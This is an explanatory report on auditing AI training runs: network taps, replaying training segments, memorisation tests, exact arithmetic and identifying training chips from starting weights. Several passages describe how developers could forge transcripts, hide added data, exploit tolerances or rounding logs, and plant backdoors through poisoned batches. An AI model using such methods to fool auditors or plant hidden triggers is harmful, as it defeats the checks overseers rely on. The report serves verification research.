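Passive splitters are ordinary commercial products. Corning sells a module for tapping optical links and has tested it with 400-gigabit equipment. It warns that other parts of the cabling also lose light, with a single connection losing roughly 6 to 13 per cent. Stock exchanges already use more complex taps to record trading, and the German exchange in Frankfurt has 60 from Arista. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed, although the hashing circuits exist in research and should fit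 on a mid-range programmable chip.

Researchers at Rice University built a prototype active warden from a programmable network switch, but it relies on everyone trusting the switch. The complete gateway is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while their 100,000-GPU example needs 320 gigabits a second. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Fides*, an open-source testbed, implements a software packet-hashing tap for inference.

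Taps on internal links are further from being ready. A splitter that takes a tenth of the light gives the tap a weak signal and reduces the working link's margin for error. Cankaya expects such a splitter to work on single-mode fibre, the type used for longer links, but not on much of the cheaper short-range fibre in existing clusters. Even on suitable links, data from Meta's data centres suggest that the lost light would noticeably increase failures. Copper can't be split passively, so tapping it would require changes to the chips that relay the signal, which would take at least a year of work before production could start.

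Amodo Design, the company working on memory wipes, has published a comparison of tapping technologies. According to Cankaya, the company is still investigating whether passive splitting works at the speeds of current AI networks under realistic conditions. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Amodo has also prototyped a device that limits how much data a tray of chips can exchange. Such a limit is meant to block training while allowing inference, but it doesn't produce a hashed record.

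A shortage of optical switches could also slow the use of internal taps. Cankaya's sampling scheme needs one switch for every 256 GPUs. Auditors would need about 58,600 switches to cover the world's stock, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Manufacturers made about 10,000 switches in 2023, and one market forecast puts production at just over 50,000 in 2029.

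## Testing the developer's account by replaying parts of the run

Memory snapshots and traffic hashes record what a chip held or sent at certain moments, but not how the data got there. The developer's training transcript gives an explanation, which the auditor can test by repeating short stretches of the training, a method called segment replay.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) described such a check a year before proof-of-learning appeared. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's federal office for information security, wanted to stop attackers from lying about their training data. The design already included hashed checkpoints and a random choice of segments.

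### The steps of a replay

Suppose a developer divides a 90-day run into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes each. The check then has five steps:

1. The developer commits to every checkpoint, and to the batches between them, by giving the auditor their hashes.
2. The auditor draws some segments at random.
3. For each one, the developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends and the batches in between. The auditor checks them against the hashes.
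4. The auditor restores the first checkpoint, including the optimizer state and the random-number state, and runs the batches with the declared settings.
5. The auditor measures the distance between the result and the second checkpoint. If it is above a set tolerance, the segment fails.

In step 1, the developer can use a hash tree to send one hash instead of thousands. The developer hashes the checkpoint hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, which the auditor stores. To prove later that a checkpoint belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, which means 14 hashes for 10,000 checkpoints.

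Neither side should be able to influence the random draw in step 2. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes taking the number from a public service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. Its system is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model.

Each segment must also end at the checkpoint where the next one starts, and the last must end at the finished model. *SciCheck* points out that a developer could otherwise commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. The auditor can check that the checkpoints match by comparing hashes, without replaying any segments.

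A transcript that passes all these tests could still be the true record of a different, innocent run, so the auditor also has to match it to the chips' memory snapshots.

*SciCheck* measures the distance in step 5 relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖replayed end − claimed end‖ / ‖replayed end − start‖

The double bars mean ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. In the one-weight model from earlier, the true run went from 2 to 2.6. If an honest replay ends at 2.60001, the error is about 0.00002. If the developer falsely claims that y was 4, the replay moves 0.4 and ends at 2.4, which is 0.2 away from the claimed end, so the error is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Choi and colleagues divide by the average of the replayed and claimed movements instead, which gives 0.4.

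### Setting the tolerance

Honest replays rarely match exactly, so the tolerance has to be loose enough for the auditor to accept honest segments but tight enough to reject false ones. Choi and colleagues call a segment (ε, δ)-reproducible if an honest replay has an error below ε with probability above 1 − δ.

The auditor in *SciCheck* sets the tolerance by training a model, replaying segments of that run, and multiplying the largest error by ten. This worked well for two of the three kinds of model in the experiments. For the third, an image classifier, honest replays varied so much that the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a segment can miss its claimed end by 84 per cent of the distance it travelled and still pass. The replay check nevertheless rejected 3 per cent of the honest runs of that model.

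False rejections add up over an audit. If the auditor replays 300 segments and wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of honest ones, an honest developer has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least one check. Wrongly rejecting only one honest segment in 10,000 would lower that chance to 3 per cent. Otherwise, the auditor has to investigate each failure before accusing anyone.

A single distance can also hide a small, deliberate change. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and rounding puts each of them off by one millionth. The distance is then about 0.032. If a developer tampers with a million of the weights so that they are off by ten times as much, the distance rises by only about 5 per cent.

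*OVIG* deals with this by comparing the sizes of the differences at many percentiles, so that a few unusually large ones stand out. It also compares gradients instead of weights, because training programs often shrink large gradients before applying them, which can also shrink the traces of tampering. The tolerance is based on honest replays on ten kinds of GPU. With fixed training settings, the highest false rejection rate was below 0.5 per cent. When the researchers reused the same tolerance with other datasets, input lengths and GPUs, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055 per cent and was at most 1.1 per cent.

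None of the attacks in the *OVIG* experiments succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the tolerance and stayed within it. That attack got past each of three earlier methods in at least one setting, including proof-of-learning and a test from proof-of-training-data. *OVIG*'s check added 14.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. However, the experiments covered further training of existing models, and *OVIG* excludes attacks on the optimizer state.

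### How many segments to replay

The earlier formula for spot checks, P = 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to segments. If 1 per cent of the segments are false (p) and the auditor makes 300 checks (n), the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The formula assumes that the auditor may draw the same segment more than once. The chance is very slightly higher if the auditor never repeats a segment, and the table uses the exact figures for that case.

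| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks hit one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 29 |

Replaying a sample of segments is a good way to catch a developer who has misreported much of a run, but it would probably miss a little extra data added to a single segment. To be 95 per cent sure of finding one false segment, the auditor would have to replay nearly the whole run.

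Berghoff reached the same conclusion with smaller numbers. If a run has 2,500 segments, five of them are false, and the auditor checks 50, the auditor misses all five about 90 per cent of the time. One false segment can also do more harm than its declared size suggests, because the developer might have trained for many more steps in it than the transcript lists. Only a replay would confirm this, but the extra steps take chip time, so an auditor who sees too many steps in the power trace could work out which part of the run to replay.

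Replaying 300 of 10,000 segments means repeating 3 per cent of the training. In the earlier example of a run with 6.2 × 10^25 operations, that is about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, or roughly six times what it took to train GPT-3. Shorter segments would reduce this computation, because for a given fraction of false segments, 300 checks have about the same chance of finding one whether there are 10,000 segments or 100,000. But shorter segments need more checkpoints, and even 10,000 checkpoints of 14 TB each take up 140 PB.

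### How the requirements became stricter

The proof-of-learning check that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 had all the main parts of a segment replay. The auditor confirmed that the starting weights looked random, replayed some segments, and accepted each one if the resulting weights were within a fixed distance of the next checkpoint. The auditor prioritized segments in which the weights had changed most.

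The method relied on the assumption that producing a false transcript would take at least as much computation as training the model. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, explain that the forgeries that disproved this exploited the fixed tolerance, which allowed results that no honest run would have produced. They add that the attacks required knowing the tolerance in advance and failed when the checkpoints were close together.

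Shavit set a harder target in 2023 with proof-of-training-transcript, which is meant for cases where developers forge the history of their own runs. It consists of a procedure R that the developer follows when training and reporting, and a procedure V that the auditor follows when checking. V must accept a true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁. The pair is J-efficient if V takes at most J time, and F-hard if no forger with less than F time has more than a 1 − δ₂ chance of passing. F-hardness deters forgery only if δ₂ is large. Shavit offered no method that met the definition.

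Later that year, Choi and colleagues narrowed the problem to the training data and called this version proof-of-training-data. The auditor must accept honest developers with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any false dataset that a developer could feasibly produce. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half.

| Requirement | Likely forger | What the forger knows | What the forger can spend |
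|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | An outsider | The final model and the data, but not their order | Less than the cost of training |
| Proof-of-training-transcript | The developer | The whole run | Possibly more than the cost of training |
| Proof-of-training-data | The developer | The whole run | Any feasible amount |

A method that satisfies proof-of-training-data also satisfies proof-of-learning. Choi and colleagues offer a set of tests that each catch some kinds of forgery.

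### Testing what the model remembers

Replay is too expensive to use on every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that needs no training. They found that a language model does noticeably better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. They measure this as

memorisation of an example = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.0 at two neighbouring checkpoints, and an example that the developer says was used between them has a loss of 3.0 at the first and 2.7 at the second. Its memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.3, as expected if the developer trained on it. If the developer never did, there should be little or no rise. The effect fades gradually over the following segments, so a checkpoint should also show traces of earlier data. If those traces suddenly disappear, part of the declared history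 is probably false.

The same measurements put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer could have left out. The auditor ranks the unseen examples by their jump in memorisation and finds the level below which the bottom tenth fall. Suppose only 2 per cent of the declared examples fall below that level. Unused examples would behave like unseen ones, so about 10 per cent of them should fall below it. The developer therefore left out at most about 2/10, or a fifth, of the segment's data.

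Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments. In some runs they left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data. By sampling just 1 per cent of the data, they could consistently tell honest segments from those with missing data, even when little was missing. They also found the memorisation effect in published Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, where it was clearer in the larger models. The effect weakened towards the end of training, when the updates become smaller. The new tests required 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training run, not counting any replays.

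The memorisation test can't find data that the developer added secretly, because the auditor has no copy of that data to test. When Choi and colleagues added either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent computer code to one segment, the test showed no difference. Replaying the segment revealed the extra data, as did a plot of how far the weights moved in each segment, which spiked at the altered one.

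The other main tool is the random seed, which the developer derives from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single example changes the seed, which changes the order of all the data. The auditor can use the memorisation test to see whether the checkpoints fit the declared order better than a random one. A match is strong evidence that the declared dataset as a whole is the one used in training, because the developer has no practical way to find a second dataset whose shuffled order fits the same checkpoints. The seed also selects the unseen text for the memorisation test, so the developer can't choose convenient examples.

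This defence, like any that commits to the data in advance, would fail if someone found data that pushed the weights in a chosen direction regardless of their current values. Choi and colleagues know of no way to make such data.

### Whether false data can match the real update

Thudi and colleagues had shown that different examples can produce nearly the same update. Suliman and colleagues asked whether these updates are close enough to fool an auditor. A developer who swaps in false data can blame the remaining difference on rounding only if it is about as small as the difference in an honest replay.

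Researchers trained four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, on census data, film reviews and two sets of images. They saved every step, recomputed each one ten times, and recorded the largest distance from the original. They then ran the published attacks, which search the available data for substitutes that give a similar update.

| Test | Distance from the true weights after one step |
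|---|---|
| Honest replay, 32-bit numbers | At most about 10^−6 |
| Honest replay, float16 (a 16-bit format) | 4 × 10^−6 to 7 × 10^−5 |
| Honest replay, bfloat16 (a coarser 16-bit format) | 7 × 10^−5 to 6 × 10^−4 |
| Whole batch replaced, 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times the honest error |
| Whole batch replaced, bfloat16 | About 100 times the honest error |
| One example in 100 replaced, bfloat16 | Sometimes no larger than the honest error |

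Suliman and colleagues conclude that an auditor who sets the tolerance carefully can detect the existing attacks. The last row is less reassuring, because large training runs commonly use bfloat16 and batches with far more than 100 examples. But even there, the attack was much less accurate when the model did badly on the example the developer wanted to hide, as models tend to do early in training. To remove an example from the whole transcript, a developer has to replace it every time it occurs.

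The tolerance is also hard to set. When the researchers replayed one of the image models, the honest error was about 10^−8 on the same GPU and up to 10^−6 on a different one. An auditor who set the tolerance from the first number would reject an honest developer who had used other hardware. These tests covered only one step at a time. Honest differences build up over a segment with hundreds of steps, so the tolerance has to be looser.

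Suliman and colleagues also studied whether two different batches could give the same update. In the one-weight model, x = 1 and y = 5 gave the same update as x = 3 and y = 7. The updates would differ if the model also added a constant, called a bias, to its output. The bias has its own gradient, which depends only on the error, and dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives x. Similarly, they prove that for a common type of neural network with one example per batch, no two examples give the same gradient.

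With larger batches, exact substitutes do exist, and there can be infinitely many. But they are lists of arbitrary numbers, while a real image contains only whole-number brightness values from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient method for finding a substitute that is also a valid image. They suspect that no such method exists, but they haven't proved it, and their analysis doesn't cover language models.

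### SciCheck's measurements

The sampling formula assumes that a replay always exposes a false segment. *SciCheck* tested this on 2,700 training runs. The models were tiny, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and learned to classify particle collisions, tell cats from dogs, or reconstruct handwritten digits. In some runs the researchers corrupted the gradients or the training data throughout, so every segment was false. The auditor replayed ten segments per run and, unsurprisingly, caught all of these runs.

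In other runs, the researchers trained for only part of the declared time and made up the rest of the record. The formula then gives an upper limit on the share of forgeries that should pass.

| Share of the run made up | Limit from the formula | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 per cent was for the image classifier, where 22 of 45 forgeries passed. In 21 of those cases, by chance, none of the ten draws landed on a false segment. In the other case, the auditor replayed a segment that was partly false, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were real, which kept its error at 0.58, below that model's tolerance of 0.65. The formula doesn't account for false segments that pass when replayed.

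*SciCheck* also tried to detect cheating from gradient statistics, without any replay. This can expose strong tampering, but it was almost useless against made-up records that reused statistics from real training. Given one such record and one honest one, the detectors identified the made-up one at most 56 per cent of the time.

Replaying ten segments took less than a second and a half, but the full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, because the auditor first had to train a complete reference model. That is impractical for a frontier run. *OVIG* avoids most of this computation by setting its tolerance from a short early stretch of training.

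*SciCheck* offers a way to save storage. The developer commits to the checkpoints from one pass through the data, the auditor draws segments from that pass, and the developer deletes the other checkpoints before continuing. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. If a frontier developer did the same every week, the hourly checkpoints from the earlier example would take up about 2.4 PB at a time instead of 30 PB, plus whatever the auditor had drawn. However, the total number of draws must not be fixed in advance, because a developer who knew there would be ten could safely fake the rest of the run after the tenth. The auditor can avoid this by giving every segment the same independent chance of selection.

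### Finding a small forgery

An auditor who can't replay everything might do better by focusing on suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues have the developer report the loss and the size of the weight update at every step, and seal these figures before the sample is drawn. The auditor then takes part of the sample from the steps with the most unusual figures and the rest at random. Because the developer supplies the figures, the auditor recomputes them during the replay.

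They tested this on LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion parameters, they altered the learning rate at 15 steps in total, and 9 of these fell into the unusual group. When they skipped 15 updates instead, only 1 did. They then calculated how many checks the auditor would need for a 90 per cent chance of selecting a false step, and timed the audits on a smaller model. The guided audits took 49 and 67 per cent less time than random sampling for two kinds of learning-rate change, but 38 per cent more for skipped updates. In practice, the auditor wouldn't know what kind of cheating to expect, so couldn't calculate the number of checks this way.

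Xia and colleagues also replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every result was bit-exact. An auditor who can count on this needs no tolerance for numerical differences, so even a tiny change to a replayed segment would show up. The auditor would still have to pick the right segment to replay.

Small forgeries matter because a developer may need very little data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. Choi and colleagues say their methods can't detect this if the developer adds a modest amount of data to a few segments. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) address the problem by checking every step during training. After each step, the auditor runs the model on the declared batch but recomputes the update only for the last layer or layers. This skips most of the backward pass, so the check is about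 three times as fast as the training step. The last layer is a good place to look because it reacted strongly to the backdoors in their experiments.

Seddik and colleagues used language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and a few hundred training examples. In one test, poisoning 10 per cent of each batch made a model refuse 56 per cent of requests that contained the trigger, up from 0.2 per cent, although the results varied widely between runs. They report that the check reliably detects poisoning at this level.

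Since the auditor checks every step, it can't miss a false one by leaving it out of a random sample. But the auditor has to do about 30 per cent as much computing as the developer, ten times as much as it would to replay 300 segments out of 10,000. Leaving the work until after the run would also be impractical, because the 90-day run in the earlier example has about 2.6 million steps, and saving 14 TB at each of them would take more than 36,000 PB of storage.

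## Reproducing the arithmetic exactly

An honest replay can differ slightly from the original result because chips round the numbers they compute, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 just gives 100,000,000 again. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

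(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 8 significant binary digits, and there the same thing happens when a chip adds 1 to 256.

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, where each output is a long sum of products. A chip splits such a sum into pieces, adds up each piece and combines the results. Splitting the sum in different places can change the last digits of the total.

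### What changes the order

At the lowest level, the chip's circuits fix the order of additions. GPUs multiply matrices in special units called tensor cores. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that an A100's tensor core adds products to a running total eight at a time, and that software can't change the order within this step. Other generations of chip group the products differently and use different approximations for functions such as exponentials. These approximations can be off by up to two units in the last digit.

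Above that level, the order depends on the kernel. Nvidia's mathematical library contains many kernels for the same multiplication and selects one according to the size of the matrices. A new release may select a different one. When Cankaya moved a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to version 12.1, the model's internal values changed by 1 to 5 per cent. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change the values.

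Batch size also affects the choice of kernel, because a bigger batch makes a bigger matrix. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of document-search systems, found that repeated runs in PyTorch gave identical results, but changing the batch size moved the results by about 10^−7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−4 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. In another program, results in a compressed 8-bit format changed by up to 0.03, because the format sets its rounding scale from all the inputs in the batch.

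The division of work among chips matters when several chips share the sums within one layer, but not when each chip holds whole layers, since the chips then only pass finished numbers along. Cankaya ran a model on one, two and four A100s, split by layers, and got identical outputs.

In all these cases, the same set-up gives the same answer every time. That isn't guaranteed for kernels that use atomic additions, in which many threads (the parallel workers on a GPU) add their results to one place in memory as soon as they are ready. The order of the additions depends on things like memory delays, temperature and clock speed, so the same chip can produce different results from one run to the next.

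Cankaya found this problem in only a few inference kernels, for models that store their weights as integers. It can occur in more places during training. FlashAttention-3, a kernel for the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, uses atomic additions in some versions of its backward pass, and so do some kernels that compute gradients for other layers. Programmers can replace these with deterministic versions.

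### From the last digit to a different model

Rounding differences carry over from one training step to the next, because a weight that is off in its last digit slightly changes the next gradient, which changes more weights. If a difference of one ten-millionth grew by 1 per cent at every step, it would reach 0.002 after 1,000 steps.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type were identical, but models trained on different types drifted further and further apart. For comparison, they also trained pairs of models on the same data in different orders. These ended up an average distance of 133 apart, while changing only the GPU type produced a distance of 1.1.

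An auditor could easily tell a false data order from a change of GPU, but a tolerance loose enough to allow for the drift between GPUs would also let smaller falsifications pass, such as some of the bfloat16 substitutes that Suliman and colleagues tried. Cankaya adds that a developer could secretly change the software to make room for hidden work and blame the resulting differences on rounding.

### Fixing the order of the sums

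The most direct remedy is to make every chip add in the same order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, built a library called RepOps that does this. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of the form

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_K b_K

RepOps always adds the products within each sum in order, from first to last. The outputs don't depend on one another, so a chip can still compute thousands of them at once. RepOps also replaces the chip's own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

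This leaves parts of the chip idle, especially with small models. On an A100, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67 per cent longer than with the usual PyTorch kernels. Training DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, took 312 per cent longer. On a T4, a GPU with less memory, the Llama model took 374 per cent longer.

So far RepOps works only in 32-bit arithmetic, because fewer chips follow the common rounding standard in 16-bit formats. Each test used a single GPU. On a cluster, RepOps would have to fix the order in which the chips combine their gradients, which Arun and colleagues leave to future work. Frontier developers train in 16-bit or smaller formats on thousands of chips, so these results are a poor guide to the overhead they would face.

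Keeping the order fixed on a single type of chip adds less overhead. Cankaya cites inference kernels from Thinking Machines Lab that give the same result at any batch size but run about 20 per cent slower. DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the deterministic kernels it built for its V4 models. According to Cankaya, frontier developers already prefer such kernels for training because they make runs more stable and easier to reproduce.

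The DeepSeek figures are self-reported. Even if DeepSeek can repeat a run exactly on its own cluster, an auditor with another type of chip might not be able to, since that chip's tensor cores may group sums differently. The bit-exact replays by Xia and colleagues are independent evidence, but they cover only LoRA fine-tuning.

Exact arithmetic also makes it possible to find where two results diverge. Arun and colleagues designed a procedure in which two companies train the same model. If the results differ, a referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find the first interval in which the runs diverge. Both companies repeat that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the referee compares the hashes again, until the dispute is narrowed to one step. The companies then hash the result of each operation in that step, and the referee recomputes only the first operation whose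 hashes differ. With 20 checkpoints in each round, the companies repeat less than 6 per cent of the training.

An auditor and a developer could do the same after a failed segment replay. If the arithmetic weren't exact, the search would stop at the first harmless rounding difference and leave the dispute unresolved.

### Logging the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add in its own order and then correct the result. Each chip computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Two chips' results usually differ only in digits that the rounding removes, but occasionally they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

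If both sides round to whole numbers and the developer's chip gets 2.5001 while the auditor's gets 2.4999, the developer would round to 3 and the auditor to 2. The developer therefore logs "up", and the auditor follows the log and also rounds to 3.

Copying the developer's rounding direction every time would cause errors, though. Suppose the developer's chip computes 2.9999 and the auditor's computes 3.0001. Both should round to 3, but the developer rounds up, and an auditor who did the same would get 4. The developer therefore logs a direction only when a value is far enough from its rounded version, and logs "ignore" otherwise.

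The method produced identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types. The researchers tested it on full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and on fine-tuning of GPT-2. Compared with training without rounding and logging, each step took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed log took up 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2.

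Almost all of this log was unnecessary. In a typical ResNet-50 step, the auditor had to correct about 25 values out of roughly 456 million, but the developer couldn't tell in advance which ones.

The log also grows with the amount of training data. The GPT-2 test used 512 tokens per step, so 20 MB per step is about 39 kB per token. At that rate, the log for the 20 trillion tokens in the earlier storage example would be about 780 PB, compared with 30 PB for hourly checkpoints. Training a trillion-parameter model would produce far more log data per token than training GPT-2. A developer whose own chips give repeatable results could avoid storing most of the log by recreating it only for the segments the auditor picks.

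Arun and colleagues object that the rounding differences may not always stay within the extra digits, and that computing in a higher precision than the model needs goes against the trend towards lower precision. They also criticise the size of the log. However, they describe the GPT-2 model as having 1.5 billion parameters, when Srivastava and colleagues used the 117-million-parameter version, so the log is larger relative to the model than their criticism suggests.

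A dishonest developer could also abuse the log. If the developer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can look for values near a rounding boundary and choose which way each one rounds. With 25 such values, a single step has 2^25, or about 34 million, possible results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be enough to plant a backdoor of the developer's choice, because every possible result still comes from the declared data and settings. They leave open what else a developer could achieve this way.

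### Imitating the chip in software

Cankaya leaves the developer's program unchanged and emulates its rounding on an ordinary processor. For the A100's tensor core, the emulator lines up the products within a window of 26 binary digits, drops any digits outside it, and adds the rest as whole numbers. For exponentials and similar functions, Cankaya ran every possible input through the chip and saved the outputs, in one case as a 4 GB table. The emulator also needs a catalogue of the kernels Nvidia's library selects for each matrix size.

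Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Each of its 36 layers has an attention block, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The emulator matched every intermediate value of the feed-forward block on four types of GPU. For the attention block, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens. Cankaya also checked a run through the whole model.

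The emulator doesn't cover the backward pass or the combining of gradients across chips. It also can't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya found that several such models gave identical results when run twice on real GPUs.

This kind of inference audit takes the developer little extra effort, but the auditor's emulation is slow. Cankaya's estimates imply that checking 3,200 prompts and answers a day would take at least 30 processors for a model with 100 billion active parameters.

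Emulating training would take far more computation. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, one step on 4 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^19 operations. At the speeds Cankaya assumes, a single processor would need about 171 days to emulate that step, and each of the run's 10,000 segments contains about 260 steps. The auditor would have to emulate small parts of a step, or replay the segment on the developer's type of GPU and save the emulator for disputes.

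| Method | Shown on | Hardware | Extra time | Extra records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | Training and inference, 66 million to 1 billion parameters; fine-tuning and inference, 8 billion | One GPU at a time | 67–374% for training and fine-tuning, 58–218% for inference | None |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | Training with 23 million parameters; fine-tuning with 117 million | One GPU at a time, three types | 20–40% for the developer, 30–70% for the auditor | 20–96 MB per step |
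| Emulation (Cankaya) | Inference, 4 billion parameters | Ordinary processors, imitating four types of GPU | Almost none for the developer; at least ten times the plain arithmetic for the auditor | The batch size at each forward pass |

Once results match exactly, rounding becomes evidence. If the recorded digits fit only one combination of chip, software and batch size, a developer who misreports any of these will fail the check. But the digits don't always reveal the batch size. When a model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, Cankaya found that adding other prompts to the batch no longer changed the result. With kernels that give the same result at any batch size, the digits never reveal it. Cankaya therefore suggests a rule could require kernels whose results vary with batch size.

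### Traces of the chip in the starting weights

Random numbers can also reveal which type of GPU was used. Srivastava and colleagues found that different GPUs with the same seed gave the same random numbers only up to a certain quantity. The RTX 2080 Ti's output, for example, began to differ from that of other GPUs when the researchers requested more than 69,632 numbers at once. That is the number of threads the chip can hold, since it has 68 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, with room for 1,024 threads each.

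In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, used the same effect to infer which chips had generated the starting weights of published models. Kasanmascheff illustrates the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. PyTorch divides the work of filling a table with random numbers among threads, each with its own sequence. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it puts the same three numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

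Real chips use many more threads. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives a figure of 2,048 threads per multiprocessor. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 multiprocessors, and the newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version. A Hopper H100 therefore uses 270,336 threads, and a Blackwell B300 uses 303,104.

If a developer commits only to a seed, an auditor can't regenerate the starting weights without knowing what type of chip the developer used. Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by generating random numbers in groups of at most 40,960, because all the GPUs they tested produced the same numbers for groups of that size or smaller.

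Training changes most of a language model's starting weights, but some survive. The model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the row for a token that never appears in the training data may stay unchanged. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for any that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the matches on weights left out of the search. Under DePue's statistical model, the best chance match among that many attempts would be about 8 standard deviations. Kasanmascheff reports that the strongest matches for the six main models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

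In the clearest result, DePue ran unmodified PyTorch on a B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Of the others, 16 were very similar and training had partly changed 8, according to a report on the Russian site iXBT, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 couldn't reproduce V4-Flash's rows, but it reproduced all 57,344 surviving values that DePue tested from the older DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 couldn't do. Changing the seed by one also broke the matches.

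DePue found Blackwell patterns in five more models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows in the test. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper chips.

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their training hardware, and it agreed with the disclosure every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026). Models with known hardware can be hard to find. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40 per cent of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform.

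The layout alone doesn't prove that Nvidia made the chip. AMD's MI300X has 304 comparable units, and DePue reproduced the Blackwell patterns on an MI300X by switching off all but 148 or 152 of them. For V4-Flash, small differences in arithmetic showed that the chip was Nvidia's. The two makers' chips produced different results for 377 of the surviving values, of which 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but DePue considers AMD unlikely because a developer would have had to set up the chips this unusual way throughout the cluster.

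### What the starting weights leave open

A match identifies the family of chip that generated the starting weights, but the developer could have trained the model on another machine. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the study's statement that the match "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". For the 24 known models, the chips that generated the weights were of the same type as the declared training chips, which makes that inference more plausible.

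Models can also inherit these patterns. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the two models are evidence of only one random initialization. Financial Express reports that Kimi K2.7-Code's weights are mostly Hopper-era, with a small part that matches Blackwell.

A developer generates the starting weights before the model sees any data. The surviving rows may show that certain tokens were missing from the training text, but they don't show what the text contained or where the chips were. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, notes that some Chinese companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia may sell Blackwell chips. The study says it doesn't establish whether anyone broke export rules.

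DePue also estimates that training V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell GPUs, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500. DePue calculated these numbers from the size of the model and the amount of training data, not from the surviving weights, and assumed that the same type of chip did the training at 35 per cent of its peak rate.

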